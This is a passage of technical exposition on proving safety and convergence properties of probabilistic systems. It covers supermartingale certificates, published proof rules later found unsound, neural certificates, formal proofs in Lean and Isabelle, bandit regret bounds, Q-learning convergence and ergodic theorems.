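Solving one equation per state works for the buffer, but not for a queue of unlimited length or a tank whose level can be any real number. For such systems, one can guess a function of the state and check a few inequalities about a single time step. If they hold, the function's starting value bounds the risk or the running time. The function is called a supermartingale certificate because its values along a run form a supermartingale. The upper-bound certificates for finite decision processes are a special case.

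### Ville's inequality

Let Y be a nonnegative supermartingale and let c be a positive number. Ville's inequality, from 1939, bounds the probability that Y ever reaches c:

P(Yₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ E[Y₀]/c.

The proof in *SCARCE* (2026) needs optional stopping only at bounded times. Let ν be the first time at which Y is at least c, or infinity if there is no such time. For each N, the earlier of ν and N is a bounded stopping time, so the expectation of Y at that time is at most E[Y₀]. Y is then at least c if ν ≤ N and at least 0 otherwise, so c · P(ν ≤ N) ≤ E[Y₀]. As N grows, the events ν ≤ N increase to the event that Y ever reaches c, so c · P(Y ever reaches c) ≤ E[Y₀].

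*SCARCE* states the inequality for the supremum of Y, but the last step of its proof treats "the supremum is at least c" and "Y reaches c at some time" as the same event, and they can differ. Suppose Y starts at 1/2 and at each step either moves halfway to 1 or drops to 0 and stays there, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. With probability 1/2, Y climbs forever, so its supremum is 1 but it never reaches 1. The inequality for the supremum is still true, because the proof applies to every number below c, but a proof assistant would reject the step as written.

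Doob's maximal inequality in Mathlib covers nonnegative submartingales, including martingales such as 1.5^X, but not a certificate that falls on average. For such a certificate, a Lean user can follow the proof above and apply Mathlib's optional stopping theorem to −Y.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) examines where Ville's inequality loses precision. Part of E[Y₀] goes into the excess over c when Y jumps past it, part remains in runs that never reach c, and part is lost because Y decreases on average. When the jumps are large, a refinement by Ramdas (2018) in *Proof of Ville's inequality* gives a tighter bound. If Y averages 2c when it crosses c, the bound is halved.

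Ville's inequality also gives concentration bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Let Mₙ again be the number of gains in n ticks minus the sum of their conditional probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, exp(λMₙ − nλ²/8) is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. With λ = 0.2 and c = e⁵, Ville's inequality shows that Mₙ stays below 25 + 0.025n for every n with probability at least 99.3%. At 1,000 ticks this limit is 50, the same as Azuma's inequality gives for that tick alone. At 10,000 ticks it is 275, which is looser than the 158 from Azuma's inequality. Because the limit holds for every n, an engineer may check the log after each tick and stop whenever the estimate seems good enough.

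### Barrier certificates

In 2007 Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published a framework for proving safety with barrier certificates, which covers random systems. In discrete time, let κ be the Markov kernel for one tick. A barrier certificate is a measurable function B from states to nonnegative numbers such that

1. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x, and
2. ∫ B(y) κ(x)(dy) ≤ B(x) for every other state x.

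From a starting state x₀, the process then reaches an unsafe state with probability at most B(x₀). To prove this, we stop the process when it first becomes unsafe. By the second condition, B along the stopped process is a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality with c = 1 gives the bound.

The two martingales that bounded the buffer's risk earlier both give barrier certificates. The value of 1.5ˣ/1.5¹⁰ at 3 is 5.85%, which misses the 5% target, while (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) gives 4.19% and proves the safety claim. Multiplying the second certificate by 58,025 gives whole numbers, and Lean can check them directly:

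```
def v (x : ℕ) : ℕ := 3 ^ x * 2 ^ (10 - x) - 2 ^ 10   -- 58,025 times the certificate

example (x : ℕ) (h₁ : 1 ≤ x) (h₂ : x ≤ 9) :          -- In every running state,
    4 * v (x + 1) + 6 * v (x - 1) ≤ 10 * v x := by   --   v does not rise on average.
  interval_cases x <;> norm_num [v]                  -- Proof: try all nine states.

example : 100 * v 3 < 5 * v 10 := by norm_num [v]    -- v 3 is below 5% of v 10.
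```

The other half of the proof is the theorem that such inequalities imply `FillsRarely`. A single proof of this theorem covers all kernels and certificates.

If the risk is below 5%, the function that gives the exact risk from each state is a barrier certificate that proves it. A rule is complete if such a certificate exists whenever the bound is true. Completeness doesn't help anyone find the certificate, since the exact risk is what they wanted to know.

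### Proving that a process stops

A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function R of the state that falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step until the process reaches its target. The time T to reach the target from the starting state x₀ then satisfies E[T] ≤ R(x₀)/ε. This holds because R plus ε times the number of steps taken does not rise on average until time T. Since R is nonnegative, ε·E[min(T, n)] ≤ R(x₀) for every n, and letting n → ∞ gives the bound.

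For the buffer, 5x falls by 1 per tick on average, so the expected time until it stops is at most 15 ticks. The true value is about 12.9, and the bound is higher because 5x is still 50 when the buffer is full. Subtracting 50 times the probability that the buffer fills gives a ranking supermartingale that is 0 in both final states and whose starting value is exactly the expected time.

The fair buffer with unlimited places almost surely empties, but its expected time to do so is infinite, so it has no ranking supermartingale. Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models*, give a rule for such cases. It uses two nonnegative functions, V and U:

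- V is 0 on a region that contains the target and positive elsewhere, and outside this region it does not rise on average.
- U is 0 exactly at the target, and it is bounded wherever V is bounded.
- For every r there are positive numbers d and p such that, from every state with U ≤ r outside the target, U falls by at least d with probability at least p.

For the fair buffer, V and U can both be the number of items, with d = 1 and p = 1/2.

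The rule works because V almost surely does not tend to infinity. Either the process keeps returning to the region where V is 0, or V eventually behaves as a nonnegative supermartingale and almost surely converges. In both cases the process returns infinitely often to states where V is below some fixed level. U is bounded there, say by H, so at most H/d + 1 consecutive falls in U lead to the target. Each time the process returns, such a run has at least some fixed positive probability, so the process almost surely reaches the target.

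Programs with several stages often need a lexicographic ranking supermartingale, which is a list of nonnegative functions. At each step, one function in the list must fall by at least ε on average, and the functions before it must not rise on average. For example, suppose a device has three jobs, and each takes 2ᵏ ticks with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the expected length of a job is infinite. The list can be the number of jobs not yet started, followed by the number of ticks left in the current job. Starting a job lowers the first number and may raise the second by any amount, and all other ticks lower the second. The device therefore almost surely finishes.

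### Unsound rules in print

In 2015, Fioriti and Hermanns published a rule for proving that a loop containing other loops almost surely terminates. The user supplies a function R that is bounded below while the outer loop continues. No statement in the body may raise R on average, and at least one must lower it by a fixed amount. The rule also limits how much a statement can change R on average.

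Huang, Fu and colleagues found a program for which this rule gives the wrong answer (*Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs*, 2019). The program starts with x = 1 and a number y, such as 100. In each round, x moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, y times, but if it reaches 2 it stays there for the rest of the round. The program then multiplies y by 4, lowers x by 1, and starts another round if x is at least 1.

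The program can terminate only in a round where x fails to reach 2. The probability of this is about 8% in the first round, 4% in the second and 2% in the third, and it keeps halving, so the program runs forever with probability about 85%. Yet the rule of Fioriti and Hermanns implies that the program almost surely terminates, because the random steps do not change the average of x and so x falls by 1 per round on average. The average falls only because x ends up far below 0 in the rare runs that miss 2.

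A ranking supermartingale must be nonnegative everywhere, which excludes x. The published rule required a lower bound only while the outer loop continues. Huang and colleagues repaired the rule by requiring every statement to lower the function by a fixed amount on average and to change it by a bounded amount in every run. Their proof uses the martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality to show that the function is exponentially unlikely to still be above its lower bound after many steps.

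Majumdar, Sathiyanarayana and Soudjani published an unsound earlier version of the rule with V and U in 2024. All three also co-wrote the 2026 paper, whose appendix gives a counterexample. In the earlier version, d and p could depend on the level of V instead of the level of U. Consider a fair random walk on 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a separate target state that it can never enter. Let V be the position x and let U be 2⁻ˣ, with both equal to 0 at the target. Each step goes up with probability at least 1/2, which halves U, so from any position up to r, U falls by at least 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ with that probability. These functions satisfy the 2024 conditions even though the walk never reaches the target, because those conditions let d shrink as V grows. The corrected rule excludes this example because U is at most 1 at every position, so a single d would have to work for all of them, and the falls in U get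 arbitrarily small.

Control theory has a similar case. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan. According to the 2023 paper's title, the almost-sure safety guarantees of one kind of stochastic barrier function do not hold.

Experts wrote these rules, and the errors were in side conditions that look like technicalities. A safety proof that uses an unsound rule can be wrong even if every inequality in it is correct, so it matters whether someone has proved the rule itself in a proof assistant.

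### Goals, hazards and behavior that never ends

A reach-avoid claim says that a system reaches its goal without first becoming unsafe. A single function can prove this if it falls by a fixed amount on average in every state that is neither unsafe nor part of the goal. For the buffer, one such function is the risk of filling plus 0.0005x. It falls by 0.0001 per tick on average, so the buffer almost surely stops. It starts at 0.0434 and is 1.005 when the buffer is full, so by Ville's inequality the buffer fills with probability at most 4.4%. The buffer therefore empties without filling with probability at least 95.6%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a version of this method for stochastic differential equations, where the guaranteed probability is 1 − 1/β. β corresponds to the ratio of the function's lowest unsafe value to its starting value, which is about 23 for the buffer.

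Other claims concern systems that should run forever, such as "if warnings keep coming, the operator keeps resetting the device". Finite combinations of claims of the form "A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often" express all ω-regular properties. To put a property into this form, one extends the state with an automaton that tracks what has happened so far.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler bets 1 dollar at a time on a fair coin while solvent and on a biased coin while in debt. The claim is that the gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever. Suppose the biased coin wins with probability 0.4. A solvent gambler almost surely falls into debt eventually. From a debt of 1 dollar, the probability of ever being solvent again is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so each fall into debt is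 permanent with probability 1/3. The gambler is therefore almost surely solvent for only finitely many bets.

Orey's theorem, a classical result, covers many such claims. If the probability of reaching B from any state in A is at least some fixed positive number, then a run that visits A infinitely often almost surely visits B infinitely often. The theorem does not cover every true claim. Suppose a chain either alternates forever between an A state and a B state, or passes once through another A state and then stays in a state outside both A and B. The claim is true, but B is unreachable from that other A state. Abate and Ichtchenko handle this by adding absorbing regions, so in this example reaching the final state counts as well as reaching B. Each claim then splits into proofs that the process almost surely reaches such regions and proofs that it is safe.

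Earlier ω-regular rules, including those of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), gave only sufficient conditions. Abate and Ichtchenko's rules are complete for almost-sure claims when the state space is countable. For claims about a probability and any chosen ε, some certificate comes within ε of the true value. These rules rely on a complete rule for almost-sure termination. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) gives that rule for programs with discrete random choices.

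Labbadi and colleagues have since proved a complete rule for continuous states. Abate and Ichtchenko's decomposition works on general state spaces, so combining the two should give complete ω-regular certificates there too. But no algorithm can find a certificate in every case, because termination is undecidable. Certificates can also be complicated. For one model of a queue with equal arrival and service rates, Labbadi and colleagues know a certificate exists but have no simple formula for it.

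### Neural networks as certificates

When nobody can guess a formula, one can train a neural network to be the certificate. Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee did this for reach-avoid claims, and they also trained the control policy. The training program samples states and calculates a penalty for each violated condition. For the condition that V must fall, the penalty at a state x is

max(0, average of V(next state) − V(x) + ε).

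Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. A penalty of 0 does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere, because they could still fail between the sampled states.

A second program therefore checks the whole state space. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual method, using a system on the square [0, 3] × [0, 3] as an example. The program divides the square into cells and uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and two nearby states subject to the same random noise are no further apart after one tick. The average change of V in one tick then varies by at most 4 per unit of distance. If every point of a cell is within 0.01 of its center, an average change of −0.04 or lower at the center proves that V does not rise on average anywhere in the cell.

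The average over the noise also needs a rigorous upper bound. The program can split the noise into ranges and use an upper bound for V on each. It gets these bounds by interval bound propagation, which passes an interval of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute an interval containing every possible output. The program adds the states where the check fails to the training data and trains again. This loop may never produce a certificate, but if the checker is correct, any certificate it produces is valid.

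The number of cells limits the method. A grid with 300 cells along each side has 90,000 cells in two dimensions and about 730 trillion in six. Steep certificates make this worse because they need smaller cells. The slope of 1.5ˣ is 58 times as large at 10 as at 0, while its logarithm has the same slope everywhere. Badings, Koops and colleagues published a method in 2025 that uses logarithmic neural certificates.

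### Which rules are machine-checked

The first formal proofs of such rules were for small programming languages such as pGCL, which has assignments, loops and random choices. For each program, its logic defines a transformer wp that takes a function f of the final state and returns the expected value of f as a function of the initial state. If `tick` is a program for one tick of the buffer, then wp(tick, B)(3) = 0.4 B(4) + 0.6 B(2). The second condition on a barrier certificate therefore becomes wp(tick, B) ≤ B in the running states.

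Hurd and colleagues formalized pGCL in HOL4. Celiku and McIver built on that work to prove how long Herman's ring, a protocol for computers connected in a circle, takes on average to recover from a bad state. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) moved the logic to Isabelle, where it could be used alongside L4.verified, a large proof about an operating system. In 2016 Hölzl formalized expected running times for pGCL in Isabelle. He defined them both by rules on the program text and through a Markov decision process, and proved that the two definitions agree, which connects the rules to the trajectory measure. He also found a flaw in the published calculation for a symmetric random walk.

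Programs with pointers and shared memory need a richer logic. Iris, a framework in Rocq, treats a fact such as "this code owns this memory cell" as a resource that code can hold or pass on. *First Steps Towards Probabilistic Iris* (2026) cites two extensions of this idea to probability. Aguirre and colleagues (2024) introduced error credits, which represent a permitted probability of failure. A proof about the buffer could start with a credit of 4.19%. It would continue with 7.17% after a gain and 2.21% after a loss, and the average of these, weighted by probability, is 4.19%. A credit of 100% permits anything, including a full buffer. The credits in such a proof are the values of a barrier certificate. The other extension, Tachis, has credits for expected cost, which correspond to a ranking supermartingale. *Iris in Lean* (2026) concerns a version of Iris for Lean.

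The most relevant work in Lean is Leonides, a tool by Labbadi and colleagues for models in which events happen at random times. The user supplies the model and the functions V and U, and Leonides turns the conditions of the rule into Lean goals. A tactic proves many of them, and the user proves the rest. The finished proofs contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's standard axioms. The Lean development includes a proof that the rules are sound, but the proof that they are complete is on paper.

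In one example, Labbadi and colleagues consider a server whose clients resend a request after a fixed time without a reply, up to R times. The server processes every copy. They prove that the queue almost surely empties, in finite expected time, whenever λ(1 + R) < μ, where λ is the arrival rate of new requests and μ is the rate at which the server can process requests. With two retries and a server that handles 10 requests per second, the condition holds if fewer than about 3.33 new requests arrive per second.

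Their larger example is a protocol by which network routers exchange updates at regular intervals. In 1993 Floyd and Jacobson found that routers which start at different times can end up sending their updates together and overloading the network. The Lean proof shows that two routers with small random variations in their timers almost surely synchronize. V is based on the time between their updates, which stays the same on average. U falls by a fixed amount with probability at least 1/4 at each step.

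### From a numerical check to a theorem

A formally proved rule still has hypotheses, such as "B does not rise on average from any state". For the buffer, this has a one-line proof in Lean. For a neural certificate, the evidence is the output of the program that checked the cells. The method is sound on paper, but the program is ordinary numerical code, which could use a wrong Lipschitz constant, skip a row of cells or round in the unsafe direction. A Lean theorem that takes the program's answer as a hypothesis depends on an unverified claim that `#print axioms` does not list.

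One way to close the gap is to verify the checker, as Kohlen and colleagues did for interval iteration. Another is to export the network's weights as exact fractions and repeat the check inside the proof assistant, which is plausible for 90,000 cells but not for 730 trillion.

Rounding errors alone are less serious if they have a proven limit. Suppose the true average of B after one tick can exceed its present value by up to ε in each running state. The error then adds at most ε per tick, so the risk is at most B(x₀) plus ε times the expected running time. With the ranking bound of 15 ticks for the buffer, an ε of one in a billion adds at most 0.0000015 percentage points. If the process never stops, the error grows without limit, and the bound is useful only up to a deadline. Requiring B to fall on average by more than the possible rounding error avoids this problem, so there is a practical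 reason to train neural certificates with a margin.

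## Proving regret bounds for learning algorithms

Checking a certificate requires knowing the system's one-step transition probabilities. If they are unknown, a learning algorithm can estimate them, or directly estimate which action works best, while the system runs. Theorems about such algorithms either bound the loss during learning or establish that the estimates converge to the right values.

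### Bandits and regret

Suppose a device can send each packet over link A or link B. Packets get through with probability 0.6 on A and 0.5 on B, but the device isn't given these probabilities and, after each send, observes only whether that packet got through. This is a stochastic multi-armed bandit, a problem with K actions, or arms, in which each pull of arm i gives a random reward with an unknown mean μᵢ.

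Let μ* be the largest mean, let Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ be the gap of arm i, and let Tᵢ(n) be the number of pulls of arm i in n rounds. The regret is the expected loss from not always pulling the best arm:

nμ* − Σ μᵢ E[Tᵢ(n)] = Σ Δᵢ E[Tᵢ(n)].

The two expressions are equal because the numbers of pulls add up to n. Bounding the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm is therefore enough to bound the regret. For the device, the regret is 0.1 times the expected number of packets on B, so always using B for 10,000 packets gives a regret of 1,000 packets.

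A device that tries each link once and then always picks the one with the better average does badly. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, the first packet on A is lost and the first on B gets through. A's average then stays at 0 and B's stays above 0, so the device never uses A again. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of packets and is at least 200 over 10,000 packets.

### Data that the algorithm chooses

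The algorithm decides how often to sample each arm based on the rewards. Suppose the device tries B once, and a second time only if the first packet gets through. B's average is then 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. This average has expectation 0.375, although B's true success probability is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because it requires a fixed number of rewards.

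The usual remedy is to imagine that each arm has an endless list of rewards, fixed in advance, and that the kth pull reveals the kth entry. For a fixed k, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of the first k entries. By round t, the number of times an arm has been pulled can take at most t values, so the sum of the failure probabilities for those values bounds the total failure probability.

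### The proof for the upper-confidence-bound algorithm

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use this idea to analyze UCB1, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm for rewards between 0 and 1. UCB1 pulls each arm once. After t rounds, it gives an arm with s pulls so far the index

average reward + c, where c = √(2 ln t / s),

and pulls the arm with the largest index. The bonus c is large for arms with few pulls, so the algorithm keeps returning to them.

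Suppose both confidence bounds hold, so A's average is above 0.6 minus A's bonus and B's average is below 0.5 plus B's bonus. A's index is then above 0.6. Once the device has sent at least 8 ln n/Δ² packets on B, which is 7,369 for n = 10,000, B's bonus is at most 0.05 and its index is below 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.6. The device therefore picks A. After 7,369 packets on B, it can pick B again only if a confidence bound fails.

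For a fixed number of pulls, Hoeffding's inequality gives each bound a failure probability of at most exp(−2sc²) = t⁻⁴. Auer and colleagues add this up over all pairs of pull counts for the two arms. There are at most t² pairs, so the probability that some bound fails after t rounds is at most 2/t². The sum of these probabilities over all t is π²/3, or about 3.3, however long the algorithm runs. Altogether,

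E[Tᵢ(n)] ≤ 8 ln n/Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3 for every inferior arm i.

Multiplying by the gap of 0.1 gives the device a regret of at most 736.8 + 0.4, or about 737 packets. This is not much better than the 1,000 for always using B, but the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of packets. For a million packets it is 1,106, compared with 100,000 for always using B.

The bound of 737 still allows the device to send about 7,370 packets over B. This is acceptable if B merely loses more packets, but not if each use of B could damage the device. The bound also applies to the average regret over runs, so the regret in a single run can be larger.

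Auer and colleagues note that the proof works without independent rewards, as long as each reward of an arm has expectation μᵢ given that arm's earlier rewards. For normally distributed rewards with unknown variance, their proof for a variant of UCB1 relies on two tail bounds that they verified only numerically. A proof assistant would require proofs of both. Another variant, UCB1-TUNED, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

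### Bandits in Lean

Degenne and Rauber proved regret bounds in Lean for the upper-confidence-bound algorithm and the simpler explore-then-commit algorithm. Their project has since become the Lean Machine Learning library. In the library's model of an algorithm and an environment, described earlier, a bandit is the special case in which the feedback depends only on the latest action.

The imagined lists of rewards complicate a formal proof because a run in the trajectory measure records only the rewards that the algorithm received. If the device uses B five times and never again, B's list has no sixth entry. In *LeanBandits*, Degenne (2025) plans to fill such gaps with fresh independent rewards from the same distribution. This requires a larger probability space and a proof that the completed list behaves like a sequence of independent rewards.

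Explore-then-commit pulls each of the K arms m times and then always pulls the one with the best average. If the rewards, minus their means, are sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, the bound in Degenne's plan is

m Σ Δᵢ + (n − Km) Σ Δᵢ exp(−mΔᵢ²/4).

For the device, m = 1,200 gives a regret of at most 158 over 10,000 packets, compared with a bound of 737 for UCB1. But choosing this m required knowing the gap and the number of packets. If m stays at 1,200 for 10 million packets, the bound rises to about 49,900, because the device might commit to the wrong link forever, while the bound for UCB1 rises to 1,290.

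The library's listed results do not include lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can do much better. Lai and Robbins proved such a bound in 1985. For the two links, it implies that B must carry at least about 49 ln n packets on average when n is large. The idea is that a device that has hardly used B would see almost the same data if B's success probability were 0.61, in which case avoiding B would be a mistake.

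Auer and colleagues summarize this result as holding for any strategy, but it fails for a device that always uses link A, because that device never sends a packet over link B. The theorem also requires the strategy to have low regret whichever link is better, so a formal statement that followed the summary as written would be false.

Proving a lower bound requires measuring how well data can distinguish two environments. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* schedules the information theory for this in its first year and reinforcement learning, including Markov decision processes, in its second. It also includes plans for executable programs. The verified algorithms use exact real numbers, which computers cannot calculate with in general, so Degenne plans to generate a floating-point version automatically from the verified definition. The regret theorem does not directly apply to that version,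 but nobody has to write the algorithm again by hand.

### Two regret theorems that need an audit

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs also has a regret bound for an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, in Faber's *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (2026). Its final theorem, `theorem-15-4`, assumes that every arm has a positive gap, but the best arm's gap is always 0. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, because no bandit satisfies its hypotheses.

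The proof uses the contradiction in its last substantial step, which cites the facts that the best arm belongs to the set of arms, that no number is less than itself, and that a number minus itself is 0. The theorem also assumes the main probability bound that a regret proof has to establish. Anyone who tried to apply the theorem to links A and B would see the contradiction immediately, because they would have to prove that A is worse than itself. Other parts of the development, such as the decomposition of regret by arm, do not have this defect.

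*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses bandits to choose which materials to test. Its Lean files prove a regret bound for linear bandits, where the mean reward is a linear function of d features of the action. The bound grows like d√(n log n). The files contain no `sorry`, but they add 12 axioms for standard facts about matrices. These gaps are easier to find than Faber's because `#print axioms` lists them. A reader still has to check each axiom, since one misstated axiom could make false theorems provable.

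### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

An action in a bandit affects only the immediate reward, while throttling a buffer also affects its later states. Q-learning handles this with a table of estimates q(s, a), one for each state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm updates the entry:

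q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α(r + γ · max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)), with the maximum over actions b.

γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. Suppose γ is 0.95, α is 0.1 and the current estimate for leaving the buffer open at 8 items is −2. If the tick brings no reward and leads to 9 items, where the best estimate is −4, the new estimate is −2 + 0.1 × (−3.8 + 2) = −2.18. Value iteration averages over all possible next states, but Q-learning uses only the one that occurred, so it doesn't require the transition probabilities.

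Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a fixed policy in a similar way. Linear TD replaces the table with a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the buffer's contents and their square. The weights converge to the TD fixed point, which can differ from the true values if no weighted sum of the features matches them.

Both are examples of stochastic approximation, which repeatedly moves an estimate a small step toward a noisy target. The standard Robbins–Monro conditions require the step sizes to sum to infinity, so that the estimate can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, and using them to move toward each new observation produces the running average.

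### What the convergence proofs assume

Dvoretzky's theorem, which Vajjha and colleagues proved in Rocq, covers processes whose next value is a function of the history plus noise. The noise must have mean 0 given the past, and its variances must have a finite sum. Without the noise, a step that starts at distance d from the target must end at a distance of at most

max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)d − γₙ),

where αₙ tends to 0, the βₙ have a finite sum and the γₙ have an infinite sum. The γₙ ensure enough progress, the βₙ allow some steps in the wrong direction, and the αₙ allow small errors near the target. The process then almost surely converges to the target.

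Q-learning needs a proof that covers a whole table of estimates, but the formal proof covers only a single real number. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that the step size in the usual form of Q-learning depends on the time, not on how often the algorithm has visited an entry. One must therefore also prove that, for each entry, the step sizes used when the algorithm visits it have an infinite sum.

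Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning and linear TD almost surely converge when the data come from one long run of a Markov chain. Published proofs in this field have contained serious errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper from 2012 whose erratum withdrew a major result. The Lean theorem for Q-learning has these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- A fixed policy chooses the actions, and the resulting chain of state-action pairs is irreducible and aperiodic.
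- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

The buffer fails the second assumption because once it reaches 0 or 10, it stays there. Restarting it at 3 after it stops makes every state reachable, but the number of items then alternates between even and odd at each tick, so the chain is periodic. Letting the buffer wait a random number of ticks before restarting makes the chain aperiodic. The policy must also try every action in every state, including actions that might be dangerous.

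Under a fixed policy, what the algorithm learns doesn't affect which data it gets, so the main difficulty of bandits doesn't arise. But in practice, Q-learning often uses its current estimates to choose actions. Zhang expects that proving convergence in that case will require major changes to the Lean framework.

### Almost a supermartingale

Zhang's proof uses a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Let zₙ be a nonnegative measure of the error after n steps, adapted to a filtration F and integrable, and suppose that

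E[zₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] ≤ (1 − aₙ)zₙ + Caₙ²,

where C is a constant and the aₙ satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Then zₙ almost surely tends to 0.

The process zₙ may rise on average because of the term Caₙ². Adding the remaining terms, C(aₙ² + aₙ₊₁² + …), to zₙ gives a nonnegative supermartingale, which converges almost surely. The added sum tends to 0, so zₙ converges too. Taking expectations and summing the inequalities shows that Σ aₙE[zₙ] is finite. Since Σ aₙ is infinite, E[zₙ] cannot stay above any positive number, and by Fatou's lemma the limit of zₙ is almost surely 0.

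For linear TD, zₙ can be half the squared distance to the TD fixed point. The average Q-learning update instead shrinks the largest error in the table by some factor γ′ < 1, but the maximum is not smooth enough for the proof. Zhang replaces the maximum with the p-norm, (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches it as p grows. With N table entries, p must be large enough that γ′N^(1/p) < 1. For 11 states, two actions and γ′ = 0.99, p must be at least 308.

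Successive states of a chain are dependent, so the noise does not have mean 0 given the past. Zhang therefore considers the estimates only at selected times that are far enough apart. Between two such times, the noise splits into a part with mean 0 and a part small enough to ignore in the limit. The required spacing is the reason for the condition ν > 2/3.

The hardest step to formalize was showing that, given the present state, a finite chain's expected value k steps later is an average weighted by the k-step transition probabilities. Most papers would state this without proof. Formalizing it took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, because Lean defines conditional expectation abstractly and `traj` allows kernels that depend on the whole history.

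### Convergence without a deadline

A convergence theorem does not bound the error at any finite time, because changing the first billion terms of a convergent sequence does not change its limit. Q-learning itself can converge slowly. Suppose there is one state and one action, the reward is always 1, and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. With step sizes 1/(t + 2)^0.7, which Zhang's theorem allows, Q-learning starting from 0 reaches only about 39 after 10,000 updates and 87 after a million. This example has no noise, so the error comes entirely from the small steps.

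A safety claim with a deadline requires a rate of convergence with explicit constants. Taking expectations in the Robbins–Siegmund inequality bounds E[zₙ₊₁] in terms of E[zₙ], and applying this bound repeatedly limits the expected error at any chosen time. Zhang considers this extension straightforward for independent samples but did not formalize it in the 2025 paper. The user would also need numerical values for the constants in the error bound, but the paper proves only that suitable constants exist.

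## Proving statements about long-run averages

Some claims about a system have no time limit because they concern averages over its whole life. Suppose that in any given hour a working machine breaks down with probability 0.01 and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.2. In the long run, the machine works 0.2/0.21, or about 95.2%, of the time. The law of large numbers for independent repetitions does not prove this because the hours are not independent, since a machine that is broken now will probably still be broken in an hour. Ergodic theory, the study of maps that preserve a measure, can handle this dependence.

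### A stationary process as a shift

Let Ω be the set of infinite runs with a trajectory measure P, and let T be the shift, which deletes the first state of a run. A measurable map S preserves P if P(S⁻¹A) = P(A) for every event A, where S⁻¹A is the set of runs that S maps into A. A process is stationary if the shift preserves P, which means that every pattern is as likely to begin in an hour as now. The machine is stationary if it starts out working with probability 20/21, because the probability that it is working an hour later is then 20/21 × 0.99 + 1/21 × 0.2 = 20/21.

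Let f be 1 on runs that begin with a working machine and 0 on the others. The fraction of the first n hours in which the machine works is then

(1/n) · (f(ω) + f(Tω) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹ω)).

An event A is invariant if T⁻¹A = A, so deleting the first hour never changes whether A happens. "The machine breaks down infinitely often" is invariant, but "the machine is broken in hour 5" is not. T is ergodic if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. The earlier example of a coin tossed once and left on the table is stationary but not ergodic, because "heads at every tick" is invariant and has probability 1/2. This process is a mixture of two ergodic processes, one always showing heads and the other always tails. Gouëzel notes in *Theory Ergodicity* that every measure-preserving map on a standard space is an average of ergodic ones in this way.

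To prove that the machine is ergodic, let A be an invariant event and let h(x) be its probability when the machine starts in state x. The conditional probability of A given the first n hours is h(Xₙ), since deleting those hours does not affect whether A happens. By Lévy's upward theorem, h(Xₙ) almost surely tends to 1 if A happens and to 0 if it does not. The machine almost surely visits both states infinitely often, so h must have the same value in both, and that value is 0 or 1.

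### Events that come back

By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, if T preserves a probability measure, almost every run in an event A returns to A infinitely often. Let B be the set of runs in A that never return. The sets B, T⁻¹B, T⁻²B and so on are disjoint, because a run in two of them would visit B and later return to A. They all have probability P(B), and infinitely many disjoint events cannot have the same positive probability, so P(B) = 0. The runs that enter B later also have probability 0, and all other runs in A keep returning.

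Isabelle and Lean both have this theorem. Mathlib's *Conservative systems* starts from the weaker-looking property that every set of positive measure contains at least one point that returns to it. It then derives that almost every point of the set returns infinitely often. For ergodic maps, Kac's theorem adds that the average time between visits to A is 1/P(A). The machine's broken hours are therefore 21 hours apart on average, counting consecutive ones as 1 hour apart. This is the same formula as for Markov chains, but the process need not be Markov.

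By recurrence, a stationary process almost surely visits a given set of states either never or infinitely often, so an accident that can happen only once has probability 0 in a stationary model.

### Two ergodic theorems

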